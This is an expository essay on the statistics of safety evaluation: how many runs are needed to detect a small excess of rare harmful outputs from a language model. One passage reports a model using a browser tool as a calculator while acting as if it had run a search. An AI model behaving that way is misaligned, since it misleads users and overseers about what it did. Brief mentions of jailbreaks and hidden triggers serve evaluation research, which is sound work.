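# How Small an Excess of Rare Harmful Behaviour Can a Finite Evaluation Detect?

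## What is an evaluation trying to tell apart?

A safety evaluation samples a language model's behaviour. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, has a person or a program label each output harmful or harmless, and counts the harmful ones. The evaluator must then infer from that count how the model will behave on requests that nobody has sent yet. A few hundred outputs are usually enough if the harm is common. But if it is rare, a good model and a bad one can easily produce the same count, very often zero, and the evaluator needs some statistical theory to work out what can be inferred from it.

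Rare harms matter because models answer so many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues pointed out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of tests but works after a million attempts in real use.

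A developer about to release a model that will answer a billion requests might tolerate one harmful output in 10,000 runs, where a run is one prompt and its one output. At that rate, the model would produce about 100,000 harmful outputs across the billion requests. That may be bearable if the harm is profanity, but it plainly isn't if the harm is working instructions for a weapon. Before the release, an evaluator judges N runs and has to say whether the model meets the limit.

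### The harmful rate

The harmful rate, p, is the probability that one run of the model, on a random prompt from a stated distribution, produces the harmful behaviour. Write D(x) for the probability that the prompt is x, and h(x) for the probability that a run on x turns out harmful, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability of x. Then p is the average of h(x) over prompts:

p = Σ D(x) · h(x)

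Two models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. One might fail once in 10,000 runs on every prompt, while another might fail every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, and both would have p = 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) sorts recent methods by whether they look for rare inputs or for rare outcomes of the model's own random generation. Random generation alone can make a harm hard to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries on which harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples.

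Since D(x) is in the formula, p changes with the prompts even when the model stays the same. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model complies with a tenth of those. Its harmful rate on ordinary traffic is 1 in 10,000, but on a test set made up only of weapon requests it is 1 in 10. The rate on hard prompts also doesn't reliably track the rate in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They compared this simulation with a test set of prompts that had caused trouble before, looking at misbehaviours whose frequency in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In the categories where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 percent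 of the time and the test set 54 percent, which is close to chance.

A model's environment also affects how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

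Sampling settings have a less predictable effect. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts received different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) when the temperature or seed changed. The lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0 percent, came at the highest temperature. Larsen suspects that the outputs at that temperature were sometimes too incoherent to count as answers.

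The measured rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that labels the outputs. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, held the outputs fixed and changed only the judge. On the same 520 responses from one model, one automated judge labelled 1.9 percent harmful, another 7.7 percent, and a human annotator 5.0 percent. Moving the cut-off on a five-point harm scale lowered one rate from 4.6 to 1.3 percent. These differences of several percentage points are hundreds of times larger than a limit of 1 in 10,000.

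Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, rather than of the model alone. That seems right, and it means that a limit of "one in 10,000" is incomplete until the developer has fixed the other four. The example assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive once released, that the settings are those of the released product and, for now, that the judge makes no mistakes.

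### Two hypotheses and a count

If each run uses a fresh random prompt, the runs are independent and each is harmful with probability p. The number of harmful outputs, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = [N! / (x! (N − x)!)] · pˣ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ˣ

With N = 10,000 and p = 1 in 10,000, the expected count is 1, but the actual count is 0 in about 37 percent of evaluations and 2 or more in about 26 percent.

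Many evaluations run m prompts k times each, so that N = mk, which breaks the assumption of independence because runs on the same prompt, or on close paraphrases, tend to have similar outcomes. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides N by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a group of k related runs. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 runs give as much information as about 5,300 independent ones. It also matters what the evaluator counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts, so readers can't calculate from those figures what share of responses were harmful, which is the rate users would encounter.

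A count becomes a decision once the evaluator has named two rates. The acceptable rate, p0, is the highest that should pass, here 1 in 10,000. The unacceptable rate, p1, is the lowest that the evaluation must reliably catch, and 5 in 10,000 will do as an example. (The distance between them is the separation gap, and the evaluation makes no promise about rates inside it.) The two hypotheses are that p equals p0 and that p equals p1. For 10,000 runs they give these probabilities:

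| Harmful outputs | Probability if p = 1 in 10,000 | Probability if p = 5 in 10,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 0.018 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 0.092 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 8.4% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 14.0% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 17.5% | 11 |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 56.0% | about 150 |

Suppose the evaluator fails any model with 4 or more harmful outputs. The probability of a false alarm, failing a model at the acceptable rate, is then 1.9 percent, and the probability of a miss, passing a model at the unacceptable rate, is 26.5 percent. The power of the test is the probability that it fails a model at the unacceptable rate, here 73.5 percent. Lowering the threshold to 3 harmful outputs raises the power to 87.5 percent, but it also raises the probability of a false alarm to 8.0 percent. With N fixed, changing the threshold makes one error less likely only by making the other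 more likely. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use the textbook terms "type I error" for a false alarm and "type II error" for a miss. They define the sample complexity of a problem as the smallest number of samples with which some test keeps the probabilities of both errors below stated limits.

A p-value is the probability of seeing at least as many harmful outputs as were observed if the model's rate were exactly the acceptable one. Three harmful outputs give a p-value of 8.0 percent, and four give 1.9 percent. The calculation does not use the unacceptable rate, so the p-value is not the probability that the model is acceptable, although readers often interpret it that way.

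The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under p1 divided by its probability under p0. An evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio. One who began at even odds and saw no harm in 10,000 runs should end at about 55 to 1 in the model's favour. Smaller evaluations can move the odds much less. Kaur considers using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 and a single harmful output has one of 1.54, so neither should change the evaluator's mind much.

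Starting odds also affect how many runs an evaluator needs. In an example from Pensia and colleagues, one source never produces the event and the other produces it with probability ε. An evaluator who is already nearly sure that the source is the harmless one needs on the order of 1/ε runs to cut the remaining chance of error tenfold. An evaluator who gives harmlessness only a small prior probability α needs on the order of log(1/α)/ε runs for the same improvement, because it takes a long series of clean results to overcome the initial suspicion.

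### The limit on every test

A different rule might do better than "fail at 4". The sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities is smallest if the evaluator fails the model whenever the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed count under p1 divided by its probability under p0, is above 1. For each possible count, failing the model adds that count's probability under p0 to the false-alarm probability, and passing it adds the count's probability under p1 to the miss probability. This rule results in the smaller addition for every count. It is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves for arbitrary distributions.

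In the table the ratio passes 1 at three harmful outputs. The smallest possible sum of errors is thus 8.0 + 12.5 = 20.5 percent. One minus that sum, about 0.80, is the total variation distance between the two distributions of counts. An equivalent definition adds up the differences between the two probabilities over all counts and halves the total:

TV = ½ Σ |P0(x) − P1(x)| = 1 − (smallest possible sum of false alarm and miss)

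The distance runs from 0, where the data cannot help tell the two rates apart, to 1, where some test never errs. For the developer's two rates, it is 0.0004 after one run, 0.30 after 1,000 runs, 0.80 after 10,000 and more than 0.9999 after 100,000. No statistical method can do better than these figures allow with the same data, so an evaluator who wants to do better has to collect more runs or record something more informative about each one.

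### Detecting, estimating and locating

Detecting a problem means showing that the rate of harmful behaviour is too high. Estimating it means measuring how high the rate is, and locating it means finding the prompts that trigger the behaviour. People often confuse these tasks, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Suppose the evaluator finds 4 harmful outputs in 10,000 runs. The p-value is 1.9 percent, which is fair evidence that the model is over the limit, but the result is a poor estimate of the true rate. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 evaluations out of 100. Here it runs from about 1.1 to 10.2 in 10,000, which over a billion requests corresponds to anything from about 110,000 harmful outputs to about a million.

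It is harder to tell from such data which prompts produce the excess. The evaluator has four prompts that each failed once, and cannot tell whether a given prompt fails every time or failed by chance. Running each of them another 100 times will expose a prompt with h(x) of one half, but will almost certainly show no failures on a prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs. If the whole excess comes from prompts of the second kind, the evaluator can know that the rate is too high without being able to identify a cause.

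Conversely, a red team, a group that sets out to provoke harmful outputs, may find a prompt that works every time. This proves that the harm is possible but leaves p unknown unless someone also knows how often such prompts arrive. *PosteriorBench* (2026) treats this kind of search as a separate problem. The aim is to build a sampler, an algorithm that produces probable transcripts containing a chosen rare behaviour. The benchmark scores methods on how many model calls they need to build the sampler, how realistic its transcripts are and how much of the range of possible failures they cover.

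### Where the question comes from

Engineers met the problem in life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a paper they submitted in 1990 was prompted by a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system failing at that rate would average more than 100,000 years between failures. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing for such software.

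A set of prompts is a sparse mixture if a small fraction of them has a raised harmful rate. Statisticians have studied the similar problem of detecting a few faint signals among many noisy measurements. In the 1990s the mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out how strong the signals must be for any test to detect them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, built on his result and on a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5 percent level, and a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. Donoho and Jin turned that objection into a test for whether a large set of results contains a few real effects. They also showed that, for some combinations of rarity and strength, a test can establish that effects exist even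 though nobody can estimate them.

Most work on rare behaviour in AI evaluation dates from 2025 and 2026, beginning with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. By July 2026, Williams and colleagues were measuring rates of a few cases per 100,000 across about 1.3 million real conversations. They add that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the binomial formula, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is a little under 10 percent.

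## How far above the limit must a harmful rate lie to be detected?

The developer in the example named an acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 and an unacceptable rate of 5 in 10,000, and asked for no guarantee about the rates in between. No evaluation with a fixed number of runs can meet the simpler requirement of catching every model above a single limit, p0 = 1 in 10,000, however many runs it has and whatever rule turns the results into a verdict.

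### Why there has to be a gap

Compare a model at exactly p0 with another at a slightly higher rate p. An evaluator could simulate one run of both by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, calling the first model's output harmful if the number is below p0 and the second's harmful if it is below p. Each model then fails at its own rate. The two outcomes differ only if the number falls between p0 and p, which has probability p − p0. With probability (1 − (p − p0))ᴺ this never happens in N runs, and in that case the evaluator has identical results for the two models and must treat them alike. Hence, for any rule,

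power at p ≤ false-alarm probability + 1 − (1 − (p − p0))ᴺ ≤ false-alarm probability + N(p − p0)

With N fixed, the last term shrinks to zero as p approaches p0 from above, so the power falls to the false-alarm probability. If a test fails 5 percent of models at the limit, it fails a model with a rate of p0 + 0.01/N at most 6 percent of the time, whatever N is, even though that model is over the limit. The binomial formula leads to the same conclusion. Under any rule, the probability of failing a model is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous and cannot jump from 5 percent to 95 percent as p crosses p0.

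The rule from the earlier example, which fails a model with 4 or more harmful outputs in 10,000 runs, has a false-alarm probability of 1.90 percent. It fails a model whose harmful rate is 1.01 in 10,000 with probability 1.96 percent, and one whose rate is 1.1 in 10,000 with probability 2.6 percent. Even a test with a million runs and a 5 percent false-alarm probability would fail the model at 1.01 in 10,000 only about 6 percent of the time.

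*Finite Sample Bounds for Composite Hypothesis Testing* (Vera-Sigüenza and Esposito, 2026) proves a more general version for data with finitely many possible outcomes. It considers two classes of hypotheses, such as all the safe rates and all the unsafe ones. If the distance between the classes is zero, no test with a false-alarm probability of at most ε can guarantee a miss probability below 1 − ε, at any sample size. With ε at 5 percent, that limit is 95 percent, which an evaluator could match by ignoring the outputs and failing one model in twenty at random.

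An evaluator who must catch every rate above 1 in 10,000 can put the gap below that limit, by making the limit the unacceptable rate and choosing a lower acceptable one. With 100,000 runs, a rule that passes a model with 4 or fewer harmful outputs will pass a model at the limit 2.9 percent of the time. But the rule keeps false alarms below 5 percent only for models at or below about 0.2 in 10,000, a fifth of the limit. Models between that rate and the limit are safe by the developer's standard, yet the rule fails them more than 5 percent of the time. This approach needs at least about 30,000 runs, because with fewer, even a model at the limit would too often produce no harmful output.

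### Catching each unsafe model, or all of them

Any particular unsafe rate can still be detected with a finite number of runs, N, because the difference between the expected counts of a safe and an unsafe model grows in proportion to N, while the random variation in each count grows only as √N. With 5 percent errors of each kind and a limit p0 of 1 in 10,000, a model at twice the limit takes about 158,000 runs to detect, one at 10 percent over takes about 11 million, and one at 1 percent over takes about 1.1 billion. The required number grows without bound as the unsafe rate approaches the limit, so no single number of runs is enough for every unsafe model.

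Statisticians call the first kind of guarantee pointwise and the second uniform. Under a pointwise guarantee, the evaluator chooses N after the unsafe rate is specified, whereas under a uniform one the evaluator must first choose a single N that works for every unsafe rate. A test is uniformly consistent if its worst-case probability of error, over all the models covered by the two hypotheses, goes to zero as N grows. Hoeffding and Wolfowitz called hypotheses distinguishable only if such a test exists, and *On distinguishability of hypotheses* (2013) adopts their definition. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) extends the negative result to data whose successive observations depend on one another. For such data too, no uniformly consistent test of a hypothesis against its complement exists unless one of the two is empty.

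*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) uses coins to illustrate what remains possible. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either at most one half or more than one half, with no gap between the two hypotheses. A test can then keep false alarms below 5 percent for every coin of the first kind and, given enough tosses, catch any particular coin of the second kind, but it cannot keep the chance of a miss low for all such coins at once. If the probability is instead either below ½ − ε or above ½ + ε, a uniformly consistent test exists, meaning that enough tosses make both kinds of error rare for all the coins at once. Setting an acceptable rate and a higher, unacceptable rate creates the same kind of gap.

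In a third, intermediate case, the hypotheses leave out only the exactly fair coin. Boeken and colleagues allow the test to suspend judgement in this case, and it can then control both kinds of wrong verdict. An evaluator could do the same for a model by using a confidence interval. The model fails if the whole interval lies above the limit and passes if the whole interval lies below it; otherwise the evaluator gives no verdict. With a 95 percent interval, wrong verdicts are rare at every N. However, for any fixed N, the evaluation of a model close enough to the limit will end without a verdict about 95 percent of the time.

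A pointwise guarantee is therefore of limited use to someone deciding whether to release a model. It ensures that testing would eventually expose an unsafe model, but it does not give a number of runs after which the absence of an alarm justifies release. Whether this matters depends on how far above the limit the missed models are. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer accepts 100,000 harmful outputs over a billion requests. A model at 1.01 in 10,000 would produce 101,000, and few developers would mind missing it. A model at seven times the limit would produce 700,000, so missing it would be much more serious.

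### The smallest detectable rate

Suppose the evaluator wants both error probabilities to be at most 5 percent. The evaluator only needs to consider a model at exactly p0 and another at exactly p1. Under a rule that fails models with many harmful outputs, a model below p0 causes fewer false alarms than one at p0, and a model above p1 passes less often than one at p1. Vera-Sigüenza and Esposito prove that, for binomial and Poisson data, the best test of "p at most p0" against "p at least p1" has the same error probabilities as the best test of p0 against p1.

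When harm is rare, the count X of harmful outputs very closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean Np and standard deviation √(Np). Two models are awkward to compare because the standard deviation changes with p. Taking the square root of the count largely removes this dependence. A small change d in X changes √X by about d / (2√X), so the standard deviation of √X is about √(Np) / (2√(Np)), or one half, whatever the rate. For counts that are not too small, √X is roughly normal with mean √(Np).

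A normal quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore draws the line for failing a model at 1.645 × ½ above √(Np0). A model at p1 slips under this line 5 percent of the time if its own mean lies another 1.645 × ½ above the line. Adding the two distances gives √(Np1) ≈ √(Np0) + 1.645, and dividing by √N gives

√p1 ≈ √p0 + 1.645/√N

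Squaring both sides turns this into a formula for the separation gap:

p1 − p0 ≈ 3.29 √(p0/N) + 2.71/N

The two terms are equal when a model at the limit would produce on average about 0.7 harmful outputs in the whole evaluation, which for a limit of 1 in 10,000 means about 6,800 runs. With many more runs, the first term dominates and the gap is of order √(p0/N). The evaluator is then looking for more failures than a model at the limit would produce, and making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. With far fewer runs, the second term dominates and the gap is of order 1/N, whatever p0 is. The evaluator then expects no failures from a model at the limit, and ten times as many runs make the gap ten times smaller, though it is still many times larger than p0.

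Physicists and chemists who measure radioactivity have long used the same arithmetic, because a detector records some counts even when the sample is not radioactive. EPA (2015), the US environmental regulator, says radiochemists were using hypothesis tests by 1962 and names a 1968 paper by Currie as one of two influential early works. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* gives Currie's detection limits for a 5 percent chance of each kind of error. If the analyst knows the background well, the limit is 3.29 times the background's standard deviation. If the background is exactly zero, the limit is 2.71 counts. These two limits are the two terms of the formula, expressed in counts.

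For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives the following figures. The exact figures come from the Poisson distribution, using the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms at or below 5 percent.

| Runs | Expected harmful outputs at the limit | Fail the model at | Smallest detectable rate, by the formula | Smallest detectable rate, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 38 × limit | 47 × limit |
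| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 7.0 × limit | 7.8 × limit |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 2.3 × limit | 2.3 × limit |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 118 | 1.36 × limit | 1.36 × limit |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,053 | 1.11 × limit | 1.11 × limit |

The formula is too optimistic in the first two rows because counts are whole numbers. With 10,000 runs, no threshold gives exactly 5 percent false alarms, so the evaluator must use a stricter one and loses some power. The two columns agree from 100,000 runs upwards.

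An evaluation of 10,000 runs cannot reliably distinguish a model that would produce 100,000 harmful outputs over a billion requests from one that would produce 700,000. The largest red-team suite that Kaur reviewed has only 2,100 prompts. With one run per prompt and a limit of 1 in 10,000, its smallest detectable rate is about 23 times the limit. If the developer could accept 1 harmful output in 100, the same suite would reliably detect a model with a harmful rate of about 1.9 in 100, or 1.9 times the limit.

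The formula also gives the number of runs needed for a chosen pair of rates:

N ≈ 2.71 / (√p1 − √p0)²

Detecting a doubling, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, requires about 158,000 runs by the formula. An exact calculation gives 157,100, with the model failing the evaluation if it produces 23 or more harmful outputs. The fivefold excess in the developer's example requires about 17,700 runs by the formula and 18,300 by exact calculation, so the 10,000 runs considered so far were too few to keep the error rates to 5 percent. Detecting an excess of 10 percent requires about 11.4 million runs. In that many runs, a model at the limit would produce about 1,136 harmful outputs and the unsafe one about 1,249, a difference of 113, while each count has a standard deviation of about 35.

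Lowering both error probabilities from 5 percent to 1 percent replaces the normal quantile 1.645 with 2.326 and doubles the number of runs, so detecting a rate twice the limit takes about 315,000 runs. Halving the gap between p1 and p0 has a larger effect, requiring about four times as many runs once p1 is close to p0.

All these figures assume independent runs. If runs are correlated within groups of ten, as in the earlier example, the smallest detectable rate after 100,000 runs rises from 2.3 to about 2.9 times the limit.

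They also assume that the developer has fixed p0. Often the standard is instead that a new model be no worse than an earlier one. The evaluator then has to measure both rates, and both counts add uncertainty. The difference between the square roots of the two counts has a standard deviation of about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a single square root, so if each model gets N runs the formula becomes √p1 ≈ √p0 + 2.33/√N. With 100,000 runs per model, the smallest detectable rate is about 3.0 times the old one, and detecting a doubling takes about 315,000 runs of each model. Currie's limits also cover this case, and NIST gives them as 4.65 standard deviations for paired observations, compared with 3.29 for a well-known background.

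### Bounds that hold for any method

The square-root formula describes a test that counts harmful outputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test does better on yes-or-no labels from independent runs. But an evaluator might keep more than the labels, such as a graded score for each output, or estimate the rate with a complex model instead of running a test. The statistician Lucien Le Cam devised an argument that covers all such procedures.

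Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes the argument out for AI evaluation as a step towards bounds on models with hidden triggers. Choose two possible models whose rates differ by Δ, and let a fair coin decide which one the evaluator receives. Take any procedure that estimates the rate. It can serve as a test: if the estimate is nearer the higher rate, decide that the model is the worse one. Whenever this decision is wrong, the estimate is off by at least Δ/2. The best possible test is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the data the two models produce. The average error of the estimate is therefore at least

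(Δ/4) · (1 − TV)

Over 10,000 runs, harmful rates of 1 and 3 in 10,000 produce distributions of labels with a total variation distance of 0.54. Any estimate of the rate based on those labels therefore has an average error of at least 0.23 in 10,000 under at least one of the two rates.

Le Cam's method needs two models close enough that the evaluator often confuses them, but far enough apart that confusing them matters. It also needs the total variation distance (TV) for the whole evaluation, which has no simple formula in terms of the distance for one run. Srivastava proves that 1 − TV after N runs is at least the N-th power of its value after one run. For harmful rates, this is the same bound as the one from shared random numbers, and it implies that 5 percent errors require a gap of at least 2.3/N. This is close to the smallest detectable gap when the evaluator expects no failures, but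 much too low otherwise. With a million runs, the bound rules out detecting only gaps smaller than 2.3 percent of the limit, while the smallest detectable gap is actually 36 percent.

Another measure of distance does combine simply. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q adds up the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

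It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never produce the same result. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, use two of its properties. Write H₁² for the distance after one run and H² for the distance after N independent runs. The first property is a product rule, and the second ties the distance to the smallest possible errors:

1 − H²/2 = (1 − H₁²/2)ᴺ

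H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H √(1 − H²/4)

A single run is either harmful or harmless. For small rates, the harmless outcome contributes almost nothing to the distance, so H₁² is very nearly (√p1 − √p0)², which is where the square roots in the formula come from. This expression produces both regimes. It is about (p1 − p0)²/(4p0) when the two rates are close, and it equals p1 when p0 is zero.

To keep each error at 5 percent, the evaluator needs a total variation distance of at least 0.9. By the two properties, N(√p1 − √p0)² must then be at least 1.66. *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026) gives a bound which implies that 4.61 is always enough. The square-root formula gives 2.71, which is between the two. So with 10,000 runs and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the smallest detectable rate must lie between 5.2 and 9.9 in 10,000, and the exact answer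 is 7.8. The exact answer makes these bounds unnecessary for yes-or-no labels, but they hold for any kind of data if the evaluator can calculate the Hellinger distance for a single run. Cai and Wu's general rule, stated in orders of magnitude, is that some test has almost no error if the squared distance per observation is much larger than 1/N, and every test fails if it is much smaller.

Recording more than a label therefore helps only as much as it increases the distance per run. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, by Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), bounds how much a tester can lose by reducing each observation to one of a few labels, and so also bounds this gain. With two labels and the best possible cut-off, the number of samples needed grows by at most a factor on the order of the logarithm of that number. Changing the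 labelling rule in light of earlier results reduces the number by a factor of at most about four. But the best cut-off is set on the likelihood ratio between the two models' outputs. An ordinary label of harmful or harmless may be far from this cut-off and could discard much more information.

### What each kind of error costs

Pensia and colleagues credit Bar-Yossef (2002) with the first explicit result on how many samples are needed to test between two fixed distributions with equal error probabilities δ. The number is of the order of log(1/δ) divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions. Their 2024 paper gave formulas for unequal error probabilities, correct up to constant factors that it did not determine.

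Kazemi and colleagues replaced these with a single formula whose upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four. With even starting odds and a 1 percent chance of a wrong decision, the formula gives between 114,000 and 456,000 runs to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 2 in 10,000. The square-root formula gives 315,000.

Bruno and colleagues also consider evaluators who want one kind of error to be much rarer than the other. They show that if the miss probability is fixed and the false-alarm probability ε becomes very small, the number of runs needed approaches log(1/ε) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which one run of the unsafe model raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is because an evaluator who wants very few false alarms must require a likelihood ratio of about 1/ε before failing a model, and the divergence measures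 how fast an unsafe model's runs raise the ratio to that level. If the evaluator instead fixes the false-alarm probability and wants very few misses, the number of runs depends on how fast a safe model's runs lower the ratio.

Misses, which let a dangerous model through, take more runs to reduce than false alarms do. If the acceptable and unacceptable rates are 1 and 2 in 10,000, making false alarms ten times rarer eventually takes about 60,000 additional runs, and making misses ten times rarer takes about 75,000. At 1 and 5 in 10,000, the figures are about 5,700 and 9,600. The ratio between the two figures grows as the acceptable rate falls relative to the unacceptable one. If the acceptable rate is zero, a single harmful output proves the model unacceptable, so avoiding false alarms requires no extra runs and every run helps prevent misses.

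## What does a test run with no failures show?

When harm is rare, an evaluation often ends without a single harmful output. The true harmful rate may still be above zero, and the binomial formula puts an upper limit on it. A model with harmful rate p produces N harmless outputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks as p grows. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence can rule out every rate at which a clean result would have had a probability below 5 percent. The highest rate left is the solution of

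(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The upper bound is therefore about 3/N, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three.

For 520 prompts with one run each, the exact bound is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. A model that fails that often would still pass all 520 prompts in one evaluation out of 20. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.57 percent also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand, so the 95 percent confidence level is not that probability. If the developer's 10,000 runs produce no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000, three times the limit.

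The same reasoning works for any number of harmful outputs. The upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is the rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would have a small, fixed probability. With that probability set at 5 percent, the upper bound is about 4.7/N for one harmful output and 6.3/N for two. The interval given earlier for four harmful outputs, 1.1 to 10.2 in 10,000, is also a Clopper–Pearson interval, but it is two-sided, with 2.5 percent allowed at each end. A two-sided interval for 520 prompts with no harmful outputs has an upper end of 0.71 percent.

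Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is, because 3/N is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate of the actual one.

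An experimenter can also mistake an absence of failures for evidence of an effect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how AI models respond to rare failures, using a tool that failed at random with set probabilities. At the three lowest probabilities, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, none of the 90 batches of trials contained a tool failure. The experimenters had predicted that the models' behaviour would collapse sharply at low failure rates, and the batches without failures looked just like such a collapse. But each batch had only 50 trials, so even at a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, it had a 95 percent chance of containing no failure.

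### Requiring a clean result

A developer could adopt the rule of releasing a model only if its evaluation produces no harmful outputs. To have a 95 percent chance of rejecting a model that produces harmful outputs in 5 of every 10,000 runs, the developer needs about 6,000 runs. A model at the acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 would then be rejected 45 percent of the time. Using fewer runs would reject fewer acceptable models but release more unacceptable ones. This rule can keep both error rates to 5 percent only if the unacceptable rate is at least 58 times the acceptable one. The count-based test described earlier allows a few harmful outputs, so it can keep both error rates to 5 percent when the unacceptable rate is only five times the acceptable one, using about 18,300 runs.

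### How far a clean result should move the odds

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]ᴺ ≈ e^(−N(p1 − p0))

so for small rates the strength of the evidence depends only on the number of runs multiplied by the separation gap. For the developer's rates and 10,000 runs the product is 4, which gives the odds of 55 to 1 found earlier.

Kaur uses this formula to define an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. The ceiling differs by direction. No result argues more strongly for safety than a clean one, so with at most Nmax independent runs the ceiling in that direction is e^(Nmax(p1 − p0)). Rescoring or aggregating the same outputs cannot raise it. If an evaluator requires the likelihood ratio to be τ or lower, and p0 is a fraction r of p1, then a clean result can be strong enough only if p1 is above

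p_min ≈ −ln τ / (Nmax (1 − r))

If p0 is half of p1 and the test need only halve the odds, p_min for 100,000 runs is 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety against rarer harms, and that developers should rely on other evidence. The formula is sound, but the limit of 100,000 runs is an assumption. Williams and colleagues already work with more than a million conversations, and a million runs would lower p_min tenfold.

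Kaur also compares a clean result with a result containing a single harmful output. The table uses 520 runs and an acceptable rate that is half the unacceptable rate. A ratio below 1 is evidence for the acceptable rate.

| Unacceptable rate | Likelihood ratio, no harmful output | Likelihood ratio, one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
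| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 0.69/N, which for 520 runs is 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate the single harmful output is stronger evidence, and above it the clean result is. Kaur takes this as an answer to critics who dismiss benchmarks. But when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, the clean result outweighs the single failure only in the sense that it favours the acceptable rate more strongly. Both results favour it, because a model at 1 in 100 would average about five harmful outputs in 520 runs. A single failure counts against the model and weighs less than a clean result only when the unacceptable rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

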